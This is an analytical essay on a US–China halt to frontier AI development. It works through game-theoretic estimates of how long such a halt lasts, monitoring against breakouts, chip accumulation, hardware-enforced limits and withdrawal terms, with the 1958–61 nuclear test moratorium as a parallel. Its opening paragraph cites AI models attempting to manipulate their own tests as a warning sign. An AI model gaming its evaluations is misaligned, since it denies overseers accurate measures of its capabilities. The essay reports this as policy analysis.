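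Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs instead of a speed limit. Examples are a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself and more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. The signs would normally appear first in the leading country, so China could accept such a rule without accepting second place. For the same reason, an American government that valued its lead would want to set a high threshold for these signs.

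### Should the United States slow down first?

Some people think the United States should slow down without waiting for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it could, perhaps without an agreement, because it would probably keep some of its lead. A real slowdown would also meet the Chinese state broadcaster's demand that American rules bind American companies, and would be evidence against Ma's claim that nobody will actually slow down.

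Whether China would respond to an American halt by stopping too depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. A halt can reassure them that the United States will stop, but it can't convince them of the danger. Suppose they put the danger at 40% and see a 20% chance that the United States will stop. They will race, because they would need to be at least 50% confident that it will stop. If a visible American halt convinced them, they would do better by stopping too. But if they put the danger at 10%, the same halt would let them race alone, which is worth 80 to them, compared with 50 for stopping.

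The case against the United States halting first is that it would give up leverage. While the United States halted alone, China would gain on it every month without promising anything. China might negotiate only after it had caught up, when the United States could no longer offer it time to catch up in return for a commitment. People who doubt China's willingness to make commitments would expect it to wait.

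This is a good argument against an unconditional and open-ended halt, but it overstates what the United States would lose in a short one. Much American leverage comes from chips, and the government can keep restricting chip exports while companies stop training stronger models. The threat to resume would also remain credible as long as American companies had far more computing power than Chinese ones. Keeping the export controls would make the halt look less generous, since they are what Beijing objects to most. But China could still see that American companies had really stopped, if it had some way to check.

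The Soviet Union matched American restraint in one case and not in another. It expanded its biological weapons programme after Nixon gave up the American one. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so Kennedy's announcement was not the only cause. But his pledge was conditional and other countries could detect an atmospheric test from outside, whereas Nixon attached no conditions and nobody could see inside Soviet laboratories.

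An American halt modeled on Kennedy's would have a fixed end date, and the government would extend it only if China stopped too. In Gan's main example, China needs a year to catch up but gains fastest at the start, so a three-month halt would shrink the American lead from 6 units to 3.5, or nearly 60% of its original size. The United States would lose a substantial part of its lead to test China's intentions, and three months is very little time to negotiate inspections.

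## How long could a halt last before a member had reason to leave?

If China answered an American halt by stopping too, each would have to worry about a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to frontier development by the other. The halt would last only while both governments expected to gain more by keeping to it than by cheating or leaving. Gan uses the catch-up time to estimate how long that might be, and gets just under 19 months in the main example and eight months with a rival more like today's China.

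### When does cheating pay?

In Gan's game, the leading country proposes how much monitoring both will pay for, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race. If it accepts, each country secretly chooses whether to stop or to keep advancing. Survival is again worth 1 and complete strategic control 4, while stopping costs 0.2 and continuing development 0.8. There are four possible results:

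| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop and share control | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other never responds | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time will restart, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The country that broke out then also gets 1.0. If the chance of discovery in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping to the halt, when q is about 32%, so a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter a breakout.

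The discovery has to come within the response window, the time in which the other country can still restart before it loses its position. Let w be the length of the window in months, and m the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a breakout in progress. The chance that it exposes nothing during the window is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this to be no more than 68%, which means

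m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, inspectors' monthly chance of finding a breakout (m) has to be at least 3.2%. At that minimum, they would take an average of 31 months to find one.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Since the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The least that deters and the most they will pay are equal when

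w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than reliably catching one. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would miss about half of all breakouts in a 12-month window. To cut the misses to 10%, each country would have to pay about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. Gan's result is therefore reassuring only if governments weigh the odds as the game assumes.

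### Why time runs out

The leader has as long to respond as the follower needs to catch up, which is 12 months at the start of the halt. During a halt, companies keep buying chips to serve their customers, and a government that broke out could use those chips for research. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower would have 16 times as much after two years. Under the square-root rule, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, it would do its own research four times as fast. It could copy the leader's frozen models no faster than before, so its catch-up time would fall by about half rather than three-quarters.

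| Months into the halt | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the agreement is worth less than 1.0 to each country, so both would rather race. Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would have no warning, because the gap between the models would be the same as on the first day.

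A promise to find any breakout within a year would also become inadequate over time. It would be just good enough at the start, but a country that broke out at month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months, so finding the breakout after ten months would be too late.

Gan's example is a halt planned to last 36 months, so it fails a little over halfway through. The halt in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

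### What moves the date?

The table shows how long the agreement could last if one assumption changed and the others stayed the same.

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
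| Leader has 55% of control instead of half | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |

Halving the cost of monitoring almost entirely solves the problem of members having reason to leave a 36-month halt. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the halt ended on schedule.

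The halt would be safer if the agreement committed the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this would lower the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month halt from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperating to 2.6 and shortens the necessary window to 5.4 months. The inspectors would have to judge whether each country's safety research was genuine, which is harder than counting chips.

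With the follower most like China, which gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, the agreement fails at month 8. The comparison with China is based on the computing power of the leading American and Chinese laboratories, but a government that broke out of the agreement could also take over other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With a seventh of American compute, China's own research would run at 37% of the American pace, and the agreement would fail somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8.

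Greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always make a halt last longer. In Gan's takeoff simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that risk, a government that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart would be empty and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. But by month 10.4 too many chips have accumulated, so the agreement works for only about four months. A way of stopping a breakout without racing would avoid this problem.

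All these dates rest on invented payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is not an estimate of what a real inspection system would cost. The game also treats every discovery as true, assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable, leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn, and doesn't let the countries renew or renegotiate their agreement. The direction of each effect is more reliable than the dates. More chips or a slower response would shorten the halt, while cheaper monitoring would lengthen it.

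### Are chips accumulating that fast?

A doubling every six months is a fourfold increase each year. OpenAI's computing power grew at about that rate in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's more recent figures are lower. The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. Growth of 2.5-fold or 2.6-fold a year is a doubling about every nine months.

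Solving Gan's equations again with compute doubling every nine months moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 27 for a follower that still starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. For the follower most like China, it moves from month 8 to about month 14. Gan tested only a faster rate, and found that cooperation would end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months.

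Growth in compute could slow further. In 2025 Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. A halt would also remove one of the main reasons to buy chips, since nobody could use them to train a better model. Members that controlled chip production could also limit the number of new chips. If the stock stopped growing, catch-up time would stop falling, at least until researchers found more efficient methods. But the limit would leave members with fewer chips for ordinary uses of AI, which the halt is supposed to allow.

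### What would a cheat have to hide?

Gan's model assumes that the follower breaks out with its whole research programme, which it could hardly do in secret if foreign inspectors were working in its data centres. Suppose the inspectors would notice any forbidden training there, so that the follower could use only hidden chips amounting to 1% of its usual research compute. By Gan's square-root rule, its own research would run at a tenth of the normal speed. Even if copying worked as well as before and its stock of hidden chips grew as fast as its declared stock, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 25 months at the start of the halt and 17 months after two years, both far above 6.89 months. Monitoring the declared chips could therefore prolong a halt more than any change in the table.

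The remaining option is an open breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and uses everything it has. The other country would know at once and have the whole catch-up time to restart. An open breakout would benefit the government that tries it only if restarting is slow or the other government hesitates.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each verify compliance themselves, using their intelligence agencies as well as the treaty's inspectors. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide activities from them. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations whose research was hard to tell apart from forbidden work, and officials could track where former frontier researchers worked. According to the draft, the top companies have around 5,000 frontier researchers.

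The weak point is inspecting undeclared sites, which requires the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would have to decide whether to restart on suspicion alone. If it waited two months for better evidence, it would lose as much time as if restarting took two months, which in Gan's example would end the agreement in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

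### What outsiders change

Gan's game has only two countries. A third that kept developing AI would make the halt less valuable to both members. Suppose an outsider would gain 10% of strategic control (another invented number) if both members stopped, and none if either advanced. Cooperating would then be worth 2.3 to each member instead of 2.5, and the other three payoffs would stay the same. The necessary window would rise from 6.9 to about 10.5 months, and the agreement would fail around month 5. If the outsider could gain 14%, the agreement could not start. Keeping chips from outsiders would therefore help keep the members in the agreement, as well as reducing the danger from the outsiders.

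An outsider's progress could be a genuine reason for a member to leave. It could also be an excuse for a member that wanted to leave anyway, or a cover for work it was doing abroad. A remaining member that dismissed a genuine fear might lose a partner it could have kept, while one that believed an excuse would give a cheat several more months.

A member's stated reason for leaving is best checked first against the number of chips the outsider has. A government that says it must leave because of a project with 2,000 old chips is probably looking for an excuse. If the project is large enough to matter, the next question is whether the member would accept something short of leaving, such as joint sanctions on the outsider or a higher training limit for every member. A genuinely worried government has good reason to accept such an offer, so one that refuses every offer has probably already decided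 to race. The timing of the member's preparations is also evidence. If it was reserving chips and assembling a training team before the outsider made any progress, the outsider did not cause its decision to leave.

Work hidden abroad leaves other traces. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and it makes each member responsible for stopping its own part. Investigators would look at who paid for the chips, who logged in to them and where the researchers used to work. A strong model from a country with too few chips to train it would also be suspicious, though distillation could explain some of its quality. The strongest evidence would be a member's army or companies using the finished model. If the outsider published the weights, however, that use would no longer point to the member's involvement, because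 anyone could use them.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They signed no treaty and allowed no inspections. France did not join the halt. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and had tested four by the end of April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that France, as a member of NATO, could be testing on behalf of its allies, and warned that this might force the Soviet Union to resume testing.

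On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing and named the French tests among its reasons. Premier Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July to get ready. The first explosion came two days after the announcement, and dozens more followed by early November, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States carried out a small underground test within about two weeks, but did not begin its own atmospheric series until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement.

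The Soviet government thus presented France both as a threat and as a cover for its allies' tests. This was mostly an excuse, since four French tests did not threaten a country that could explode dozens of bombs in two months, and Khrushchev was under much more pressure over Berlin. But the Soviet government could use that excuse because France had not joined the moratorium.

Other countries could easily detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but not the preparations that gave the Soviet Union its head start. With an AI breakout, both would be harder to detect. A training run produces no blast, the data centres would already be running, and planning a run looks much like ordinary work with AI.

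President John F. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. When the country joined the 1963 test ban treaty, its military leaders insisted on staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. A member of an AI halt could likewise keep a team and a tested plan for restarting. This would shorten its response, and in Gan's example the halt could last about four months longer for each month saved. The other country's inspectors might not be able to tell such a plan from preparation for a breakout, but declaring it in advance and letting the inspectors visit would help.

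Arms control continued after the moratorium collapsed, and the same three governments signed the 1963 treaty less than two years later. The Soviet tests did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. The American arsenal was already large enough to deter an attack, so the United States did not have to respond quickly. Members of a halt would have no such protection if a lead in AI were decisive.

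### Inspection or limits built into chips?

Members could rely on inspectors and on chips that report how they have been used, which would leave every government physically able to break the rules. Or they could build the rules into the chips, so that the hardware blocks forbidden training runs. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare how well the two kinds of agreement would hold.

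Their model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If winning a race is worth V, the chance of catastrophe in a race is p, and the first country to cheat wins with probability q, cheating doesn't pay as long as

V(1 − p)q < 1

If winning were worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (V = 1.5) and p were 10%, a country would need a 74% chance of winning before it cheated. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance would be enough.

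Aarne and Petrie think inspection would probably hold better than limits built into the chips, although built-in limits look safer. Their reason is how each would affect q. If inspectors find a breakout quickly, the other country can start racing almost at once, and the cheat's chance of winning stays near 50%. If one country secretly finds a way round built-in limits, its rival has to unlock its own hardware before it can respond, and a single software flaw might free a very large number of the cheat's chips at once. Built-in limits would be better only if a country could do irreversible harm within hours of breaking the rules, which Aarne and Petrie consider implausible at present.

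Inspection also has a drawback, because members could use all the chips they had accumulated to race as soon as the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie warn that this race could be extremely fast and dangerous, though they add that fear of it might discourage governments from leaving. The same growing stock of chips shortens the response window in Gan's game. Built-in limits would keep those chips out of use for as long as the limits worked.

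Both kinds of agreement need chips that rivals can trust. The report suggests testing one in every thousand chips, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

Chips could also need a new licence every few months. If a government claimed that some of its chips had gone missing in transit when it had really moved them to a secret site, those chips would stop working without a new licence. It is unclear who should sign the licences. If every government has to sign, one that had found a way round the limits could refuse and shut down everyone else's chips. If one signature is enough, a cheating government could secretly renew an old licence for itself. Two countries alone can't avoid both problems. Recording every signature in tamper-proof hardware might expose a licence being renewed twice, but nobody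 has yet worked out the details. A group of smaller states could act as a third signatory, although any two signatories could then threaten the other.

Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option, mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large clusters. A frightened government could then respond without racing, so its threat would be believable even if it thought a race would probably end in catastrophe. But using the switches would shut down existing models that companies and public services depended on. If one country secretly disabled the switches in its own data centres, it could disarm the other without warning. Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them from a member that broke out. The hosts would have considerable power over both members. The draft includes neither measure.

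### Terms for leaving and for ending the halt

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A member may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, the other members would supervise the removal or disabling of the departing member's large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

These terms might work for a small state, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China dismantle its data centres. For a great power, the clause's practical value is the year's warning, which is longer than the 6.89 months the other country needs in Gan's example. A government planning a breakout would not give warning, so the clause protects members only from those that leave honestly.

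A long notice period also leaves a member exposed to outsiders. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months instead. Finke imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to limit training compute, after which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. With a four-month notice period, a member that gave notice as soon as construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. With a 12-month period, it could have to wait another eight months while the outsider trained its models.

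The right period therefore depends on whom members fear most and on the training limit. Finke assumes a limit so high that exceeding it would take a whole frontier data centre. The draft treaty's limit is much lower, and an outsider with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month, so even four months might be too long. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Members could avoid the choice by responding to an outsider together. The council could raise the training limit for every member to the outsider's level. This would loosen the halt, but no member would have to leave to protect itself, and the gap between members could stay as it was.

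Clauses that let a member leave over extraordinary events are easy to stretch. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states, though the treaty bound only Washington and Moscow. North Korea cited a similar clause when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that it has left. An AI agreement could define the event more narrowly, for example as an outsider's training run above a stated size, with the evidence available to every member.

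A government may also find a halt easier to join if it knows how the halt is supposed to end. Finke looked at eight international agreements, including arms control and environmental treaties, and found that none specified the conditions under which it would no longer be needed. Their exit terms mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

A fixed date is the simplest condition for ending a halt. Everyone can tell when it has passed, and near the end breaking out is no longer worthwhile, because the other country will restart before the cheating country can catch up. But AI companies could use the last year to buy chips and plan training runs, and the date might arrive before anyone knew how to make stronger models safe. A condition based on safety would be closer to the purpose of the halt, but much harder to judge. Companies would work to meet its wording whether or not their models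 were safe. If the condition were a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident.

Finke would combine the two. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for resuming development, covering loss of control, misuse and harm to society. The conditions would need the members' agreement. By then each government would know which country stood to gain from a restart, probably the one that had accumulated the most chips over the five years, so the leader might favour easy conditions and the follower hard ones. If the members could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. An extension would also need their agreement, so a member that wanted to race might be able to end the halt just by refusing. Finke suggests that the consent of some members could be enough, but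 if they overruled the United States or China, that country would probably leave.
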